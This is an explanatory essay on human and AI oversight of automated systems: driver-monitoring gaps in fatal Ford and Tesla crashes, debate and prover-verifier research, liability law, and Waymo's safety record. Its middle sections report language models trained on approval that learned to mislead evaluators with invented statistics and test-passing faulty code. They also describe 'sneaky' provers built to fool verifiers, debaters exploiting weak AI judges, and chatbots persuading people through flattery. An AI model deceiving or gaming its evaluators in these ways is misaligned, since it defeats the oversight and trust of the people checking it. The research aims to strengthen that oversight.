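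A camera measures attention more directly. In Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns each glance to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell, and counts only glances at the windscreen as attentive. A driver who looks elsewhere for five seconds gets a warning. If she doesn't look back at the road, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes.

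Two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed gaps in this system. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles per hour on BlueCruise hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane at night, killing the Honda's driver. Moments earlier, another car had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The Ford's camera recorded where its driver looked during the last five seconds before the crash.

| Where the driver looked | For how long |
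|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The software classified him as attentive throughout. A 0.2-second glance at the road restarted its five-second count, so he could spend four of the last five seconds looking at the screen without a warning. He had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds during the last half minute.

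The car did not brake either. Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 miles per hour it would not slow for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford feared that the car would otherwise brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not state this limit. Ford could have disclosed it without explaining how any network worked, but disclosure might not have prevented the crash. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor, and the driver was hardly looking at the road.

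In Philadelphia, a Ford on BlueCruise drove at about 72 miles per hour through a roadworks zone with a limit of 45. It hit two stationary cars and killed both drivers. The Ford's driver had been drinking, and the system was not built to detect impairment. The system's camera recorded her as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. But an image from two seconds before the crash showed a rectangular object in her hand, probably a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person sit in the same position in an identical car and look at a phone there, the software consistently recorded him as looking at the road.

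Ford pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, KTVZ reported. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism that the system, even when working as Ford intended, could not recognise these kinds of distraction. The NTSB still named the drivers' failure to respond as the main cause of both crashes. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date in March 2026, according to Newsday.

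Stricter monitoring is already possible. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings in Europe, sets the following requirements for its top rating.

| | Ford's system in these crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warns after 5 seconds | Warns after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Does not add them up | Detects 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
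| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Does not detect it | Must detect it |

The San Antonio driver's glances add up to well over ten seconds within a 30-second period, so a system that met this standard should have detected the pattern. At his speed, lowering the limit for a single glance from five seconds to three would also reduce the distance the car travels before the first warning from about 167 metres to 100.

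Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to have systems that warn distracted drivers. The United States has no equivalent standard, but the NTSB has recommended one that would require systems to add up short glances away from the road and tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road.

### Do reminders make drivers attentive?

Reminders change what drivers do. In an IIHS study cited by the NTSB, a small group of Tesla drivers used a system that required hands on the wheel, and they triggered its first warning every 3.2 miles on average. The IIHS reported in 2024 that the warnings escalated much less often after the first week. This is some of the best evidence that monitoring works, because the drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated. But the study measured how they responded to warnings, and the IIHS cautioned that they might not have been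 driving more attentively.

A driver can learn what the monitor requires and do no more than that. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the torque sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The San Antonio driver's brief glances at the road similarly restarted the count on Ford's camera, whether or not he knew it. A stricter monitor makes this harder by requiring longer looks at the road, but it still cannot detect whether the driver is thinking about what she sees. In some experiments, drivers noticed a hazard but expected the car to deal with it, so even perfect eye tracking would not have produced a response in time.

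Monitoring may work better when someone other than the driver sees the results. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem, though it had no crash figures to show how well they worked. Private motorists have no supervisor and probably would not want one.

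Makers can also give the driver more to do. Some systems let her make small steering corrections without switching the assistance off. These cars stay less precisely centered in the lane, and research that the NTSB cites found that drivers stay more engaged because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. This works only if the driver keeps her hands on the wheel, so a maker that wants the benefit can't offer hands-free driving.

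## Can other AI systems help a lay person judge?

If a lay person cannot tell whether one system's answer is right, a second system might help her by pointing out any errors, much as the drawn path did in the maze experiments. Reading the second system's objections takes minutes, so they could not have helped the drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia. They might help a loan officer, or a shop owner who asks a chatbot about tax.

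The helper would usually be a language model too, and the way companies train these models is a reason to be wary of its help.

### Training on approval

Companies train most language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and pick the ones they prefer, a separate model learns to predict these preferences, and the company adjusts the language model until its answers score well. The score can rise because more of the answers are right, but also because the wrong ones look right.

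Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after it was trained with RLHF. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

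| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted approval of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely made the models more accurate. On the reading questions, they learned to back wrong answers with invented statistics and to stop contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs passed the few tests people wrote but failed harder ones. People spent at least as long on these outputs as on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the difference. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models misled people far less often.

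These figures may be a poor guide to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and the drop in error-spotting that Zhu and colleagues measured after preference training also suggests this. But this table can't establish how large the effect is.

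Ordinary users have difficulty noticing when an AI adviser is misleading them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to defend. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of bad advice persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one with a record of good advice. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% and 38% respectively, and the researchers concluded that the chatbot's record made no difference. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people.

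Feedback of this kind is scarce outside a laboratory. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

### Two advisers instead of one

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a remedy called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them herself. The proposal assumes that it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one.

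*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two possible answers over three rounds, using up to 150 words per turn. Software marked quotations as verified if they matched the story. Other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time.

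Human judges chose correctly 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. The figures for AI judges were 48%, 54% and 76%.

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters did. If that held generally, debate would solve much of the problem with approval training, because an opponent would be as skilled at attacking a false claim as the first model was at defending it.

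But these judges had a great deal of support. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people, kept 21 of them after a test phase, and held five weeks of trial rounds before the final experiment. The judges could also trust the verified quotations. The researchers acknowledge that without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

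### Debates without a text to quote

Later experiments tested debate with less-trained judges and weaker evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. The AI systems could cite reference sources.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the debaters no hidden text. Their 507 participants judged statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life", using only the debaters' arguments. In the table, the first figure for Khan and colleagues comes from judges who had no help. The other first figures come from judges who answered once before hearing any arguments and again afterwards.

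| Experiment | Evidence available to the judge | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped in all three experiments, while a single adviser helped only where the judge could rely on quotations. Rahman and colleagues found that only 49.3% of people who began with the right answer kept it when a single adviser argued for the wrong one.

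The 16-point rise in the last row is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited about half of their judges from people with a false belief about the topic, so the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. A debate that merely confused everyone into guessing would have raised accuracy by almost nine points. The percentages also imply a group of about 92 people, which is too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than guessing.

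People did better when several of them voted after reading the same debate. With each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold.

Researchers haven't settled whether truth has a natural advantage in an argument. Khan and colleagues found an advantage that grew with the debaters' skill, but their debaters could prove what the story under debate said. Jones and colleagues found little advantage for true claims unless people were already very confident in their first answer. Their chatbots had no opponent, so the result doesn't refute the case for debate. It does suggest that people need something besides the quality of the argument to recognise the truth.

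Replacing the human judge with another AI would save the user time, but the results are inconsistent. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of a much smaller judge, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) offers an explanation, based on AI judges of computer code and logic problems. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Where debate failed, judges checked much less once a critic had joined in. The people who opened fewer source documents when they had an explanation to read behaved similarly. Elasky also found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. This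 would be much easier for a user, who could ask a second chatbot to find fault with the first one's answer, but she would still have to check its criticisms.

### Answers that a weaker model can check

A maker can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with primary-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions. A small one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. The prover played two roles:

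| Role | What earned the prover a reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful | A correct solution that convinced the verifier |
| Sneaky | A wrong solution that convinced the verifier |

After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked on one verifier seldom worked on the next. Ideally, the final verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution, however cleverly written.

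In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution set out the steps properly and then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. A later one multiplied correctly but calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5, which made the father 75. A reader has to compare the calculation with the question to catch this error.

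The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only to get correct answers had made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily trained ones. When the prover was trained with the game instead, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately from round to round, even though only a small model had checked solutions during training.

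Checkable solutions were less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The game improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put final accuracy at 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. This gap is far larger than the point or two of accuracy that good readable models lose on loan data.

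The formula for joint accuracy shows what share of errors the user would have to repair to make up for the checkable model's lower accuracy. Suppose she accepts every correct solution from either model and repairs 20% of the hard-to-read model's errors. She and that model then reach a joint accuracy of 84%. To do better with the checkable model, she must repair more than 60% of its errors. She might still prefer the checkable model if she could pass doubtful cases to an expert, since she would then only have to spot the errors.

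Making solutions easier to check may not have to reduce accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues noted that their prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text, and suggested separating the two tasks. Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. One model solved the problem, and a "translator" rewrote the solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model they trained with the ordinary prover-verifier game, but they did not test whether people could check the translations.

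A translation also might not describe how the solver reached its answer. This hardly matters for a sum, because each step can be checked regardless of how it was produced. It matters more to someone who is refused a loan in the European Union, who may be entitled to know the procedure the bank actually applied to her.

### What an ordinary user would need

Checkable answers require the least effort from the user, because the maker does all the training in advance and the user reads one solution instead of a debate. The user must still be able to follow the steps, and the maker needs many training problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues had such problems for school mathematics, but they would be much harder to collect for legal or medical advice.

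Debate takes more time. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study spent about 11 minutes on each claim. At that rate, the loan officer would need more than 14 hours to clear her 80 files, so she could use debate only for the few she doubted most. A vote would require several officers for each file.

She does have one advantage over Carro and colleagues' participants, because the bank's records can serve the same purpose as the story. If two models disagree about whether a late payment was the bank's mistake, software can verify their quotations from the account history. But no record shows whether the applicant will repay a future loan, so neither model could prove its case on that question.

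The experiments also made judging simpler than it usually is, because researchers supplied two answers and made sure that one was right. A shop owner who asks a chatbot about tax receives one answer and may not know the alternative. If she asks a second model to argue against it, both models may be wrong, particularly if they were trained on similar data.

A company that is still training its model can meet these conditions more easily, and researchers developed debate mainly for use in training. The company can pay and train judges, give them time, and test them on questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 research in which debate during training made models less likely to exploit flaws in how the company scored them. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the AI judge.

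## The case for testing the system and making its maker answer

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium steadies the mood of psychiatric patients. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) used such examples to argue that opacity is no reason to reject an accurate system. Doctors know little about the underlying causes of many diseases, so they routinely act without a full theory. Rigorous trials are often more reliable than the theories offered to explain their results.

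On the same reasoning, a passenger doesn't need to know how a car recognises cyclists if tests show that it seldom hits them. This argument is attractive given the experiments on explanations, in which people often failed to spot errors even with help. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises doctors against straightforward uses of opaque systems, but treats London's point as the best objection to that advice.

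The comparison with drugs has limits. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out the objection that doctors can often expect a drug to work much as it did in the trial, whereas a learned model may do badly at another hospital in the same city. A test therefore supports using a system only in conditions like those tested. Patients can also refuse a drug, but Paul, the cyclist in the earlier example, had no say in whether Ruth's car drove itself past him. And a drug company has to convince a regulator before it sells anything, so the analogy supports checking AI systems strictly as well as tolerating their opacity.

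### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Even a well-tested car will sometimes injure people. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

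Suppose a maker has 500,000 cars on the road, and each year 20 of them hit cyclists at dusk. Each crash costs $1 million. A $4 million update would halve the number of crashes and save $10 million a year. The drivers might achieve the same by watching more closely, but if the extra effort costs each of them the equivalent of even $50 a year, the total is $25 million, more than the $20 million cost of all the crashes. The maker is also more likely to discover the problem, because it can compare records from the whole fleet, while Ruth learns only from her own crash and improves only her own driving.

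In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. A court that uses this test doesn't have to work out what the right precaution was. The test suits opaque systems because a judge can hold the maker liable without knowing why the network missed Paul.

The maker is not always the party that could most easily have prevented a crash. The Ford driver in Philadelphia could easily have avoided driving after drinking. But an update can put a new fault into every car overnight, and this strengthens the case against the maker because no driver could have tested the update first.

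### Careless drivers and withheld cars

If makers pay, drivers may take less care. This objection does not apply to driverless taxis, whose passengers do not drive, but it does apply to driver assistance. Even there, the maker can influence how careful drivers are. Ford could have designed its camera to warn drivers after three seconds instead of five, and would have had more reason to do so if it had to pay for part of the harm from distraction. Dividing the loss between maker and driver gives both a reason to prevent it.

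Makers might also keep useful products off the market. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Ordinary compensation probably would not keep a safer car off the road, but large punitive awards could. Suppose an ordinary car causes $1,000 of harm a year and a driverless one $200. The maker adds $200 a year to the price, but the owner saves about $1,000 on insurance, so the driverless car is still the better buy. This stops being true if juries award more than five times as much against a company as they would against a driver for the same injury.

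Unclear law can hold products back too. Wu (2026) reports in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*, an article in the business news outlet Yicai, that Chinese carmakers were generally cautious about mass-producing cars with conditional automation while no national law settled who was responsible for violations and accidents. Such cars may reach the market sooner if the law clearly makes the maker liable than if it leaves the maker's liability uncertain.

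### How many miles are enough?

London's argument requires a system that tests have shown to work. This is hard to show for driverless cars because road deaths are so rare. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

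If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, testers need enough miles that a car with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

Human drivers average 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower death rate, a test would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and the chance of their having none is about 5%. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to complete the test. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

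Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer when the difference is small. If the cars' true death rate is 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock found that a test of 5 billion miles has an even chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, so 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% drop in the injury rate.

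Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show that their cars were safe by test driving alone before releasing them. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has called the paper dated. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation still holds, and that aerospace researchers had published similar results almost 25 years before the paper.

### The record of one driverless fleet

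When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In September 2026 it published results for more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The table compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives.

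| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo left out freeways, where its cars have driven little, and gave more weight to the districts where they drive most. It also raised the human figure for injury crashes to account for the 32% that, by a federal estimate, go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo made no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries,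 which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its cars.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across five areas, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. But even in Los Angeles, where the gap was smallest, human drivers had almost three times as many injury crashes per mile, so the benchmark would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result.

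*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that also found about 80% fewer injury crashes, so the advantage has lasted while the mileage grew nearly fortyfold. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. Waymo worked on this study with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Much of the evidence on Waymo's cars comes from the company, though it publishes the data for others to check.

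The record does not yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and thinks it has too few miles to test them separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum.

### What crash rates leave out

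The comparison uses the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. If they had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower than theirs, compared with 82% lower than the average.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city streets the company has mapped in advance. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The cities have little snow, so the results provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Waymo also pools the miles from many versions of its software, because splitting them would leave too few for each version. A company that updates its whole fleet can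 fix a fault quickly, but part of its safety record then comes from software the cars no longer use.

Crash rates leave out some of the harm that driverless cars cause. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo cars have delayed emergency crews and driven through construction zones. If an ambulance arrives late because a taxi blocks the street, the crash rate doesn't include the harm to the patient. In July 2026 the federal government was drafting rules on how driverless cars behave, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026).

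These incidents support the objection that tests miss rare conditions. A situation that arises once in a million miles would have come up only about 270 times in Waymo's record. A power cut can also confuse many cars at once, whereas human drivers would not all make the same mistake. Driving more miles is a slow way to find such problems, but engineers can stage rare events on a test track or simulate them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each human driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But engineers can simulate only the events they think of, so some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale. If the maker is liable, strangers in the street at least do not have to bear the cost of that uncertainty.

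### The safety case and who checks it

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence. It begins with a claim, such as "this car does not pose an unreasonable risk to people crossing the road at dusk". The maker divides the claim into smaller ones: the sensors detect a person in poor light, the software predicts where she is going, and the brakes act in time. It has to support each with evidence from track tests, simulations or road data. A reader can look for any claim that lacks support. In a safety case for Uber's car in Tempe, the claim about prediction would have failed for anyone crossing away from a crosswalk, because Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians there.

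Makers write their own safety cases and may choose flattering evidence, so it matters who reads them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would require a safety case before anyone could sell a car with automation of Level 3 or higher. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions the car is designed for, the analysis of hazards, and the maker's criteria for deciding that the car performed well enough. The maker would have to give it to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, on request, but would not need NHTSA's approval before selling the car, which makes this a much weaker check than drug companies face.

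The bill would also stop states from banning a car that has a safety case. Makers that complied with the federal rules could still face ordinary lawsuits, in which victims could challenge a safety case that no official had examined. In June 2026 the parties on the responsible House committee had not agreed on the bill, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The truck rules named in that title had cleared only a committee. They set a more definite standard, requiring the safety case to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Later that month NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary scheme for driverless cars after companies indicated that few would take part and safety advocates objected that a voluntary scheme was not enough (Covington, 2026).

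China has gone further by approving GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for cars with Level 3 and Level 4 automation, which it plans to bring into force on 1 July 2027. Wu describes it as a uniform safety threshold that cars must meet to enter the market, and a Yicai headline mentions a 17-page appendix on safety files. The industry ministry already decides which models may take part in trials. It admitted the first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one for congested city roads and the other for motorways.

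In Britain, the government will decide whether to authorise each self-driving vehicle, under a system it expects to have fully in place in the second half of 2027. CMS (2026) lists the ten draft safety principles that would guide these decisions and serve as a benchmark for yearly reviews of the vehicles' performance. The principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, behaving predictably, interacting safely with emergency services, and driving autonomously only within design limits. The consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026.

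British law requires the principles to aim for at least the safety of a "careful and competent" human driver. This is a higher standard than that of the average driver in Waymo's comparison, so a record like Waymo's would not by itself prove that a car meets it. Including emergency services also covers a kind of failure that crash rates miss.

### Explanations for investigators

None of the ten British principles requires a car to explain its decisions. The closest one requires predictable behaviour, which a pedestrian can judge by watching the car. The American bill would require the maker to explain a lot to the regulator, including how the car anticipates and responds to a possible crash. Its requirements for the driver of a Level 3 car are much simpler. The car must show clearly whether it is driving and whether she has to be ready to take over, and must give her enough time to do so.

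This division seems right for driving. The log from the Tempe crash showed that the software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. The operator could not have used that information in the 5.6 seconds before impact, but investigators could study it for months, and engineers could use it to correct every car. It helps a driver more to be told plainly what the system cannot do, for example that Ford's cruise control would not slow for certain stationary vehicles at motorway speeds. Cui Dongshu, a Chinese car industry official whom Wu quotes, says China's mandatory standards require makers to tell users about such limits.

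Loan decisions are different. Good average results do not help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, and she has time to look for the mistake.

The American bill, the Chinese standard and the British principles concern cars that can drive themselves for at least part of a journey. They would not cover Ruth's car, because it has only driver assistance, which leaves her in charge throughout. If she and Paul cannot settle his claim, a court will have to decide how much of the blame is hers.

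## How courts divide blame between driver and maker

A federal jury in Miami faced that kind of decision in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*, after a driver using Autopilot looked down for his phone and killed a stranger. It was the first case about a fatal Autopilot crash to reach a federal jury, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash, but Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the driver in that case had been drinking and that the claim was his own. The victims in Miami were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

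### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane country road a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. The road meets another at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had parked a Chevrolet Tahoe on the far side of the junction and were standing beside it.

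The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, and its cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on this road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while Autopilot kept steering. He then dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. In those seconds the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a message on the screen. The Tesla ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple. Benavides Leon died and Angulo suffered serious injuries.

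McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) away if he had been looking. At 62 miles per hour, that distance takes 11 seconds to cover. The car had much less time. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes a video that the plaintiffs' side made from the car's data, in which the car detects the Tahoe at about 52 metres and a pedestrian at about 35. The figures below assume hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared.

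| Speed | Distance needed to stop | If the car brakes at 52 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 62 mph | 55 m | Hits the Tahoe at about 15 mph |
| 45 mph | 29 m | Stops 23 metres short |

McGee's foot on the accelerator therefore made the crash much harder to avoid. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal also switched off Autopilot's speed control and the car's automatic emergency braking. The plaintiffs argued that the radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away, which would have left almost four seconds before the crash.

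McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job. But he thought it would stop for a parked car. He told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

His record with Autopilot helped both sides. In three months of ownership, Tesla's software had given him 23 "strikeouts" for repeatedly ignoring its warnings to pay attention. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have brought another. A driver with that history is plainly careless, but Tesla had recorded all of it and still let him keep using Autopilot.

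### What Tesla could have designed differently

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims that Tesla had built this particular car defectively and had negligently misrepresented it, according to Fortune (2025). She let the jury hear claims that Autopilot's design was defective and its warnings inadequate.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla on appeal, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had. The objections in the last column come from the brief and from the plaintiffs' experts, who conceded several points under questioning.

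| Missing feature | How it might have helped | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which blocks Autopilot on roads it was not designed for | McGee would have had to steer, and so to look up | He could still have sped up and reached for his phone |
| A camera that watches the driver | It could have warned him as soon as he looked down | Few cars had one in 2019 |
| Automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane | The car would have slowed before the junction | False alarms could make a car brake suddenly in traffic |

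Geofencing looks like the plaintiffs' best argument. Tesla's manual said the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. After the 2016 Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, confine their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla did not respond. It contends that NHTSA, the safety regulator, later rejected the recommendations. Even so, the company knew about both ideas before McGee bought his car.

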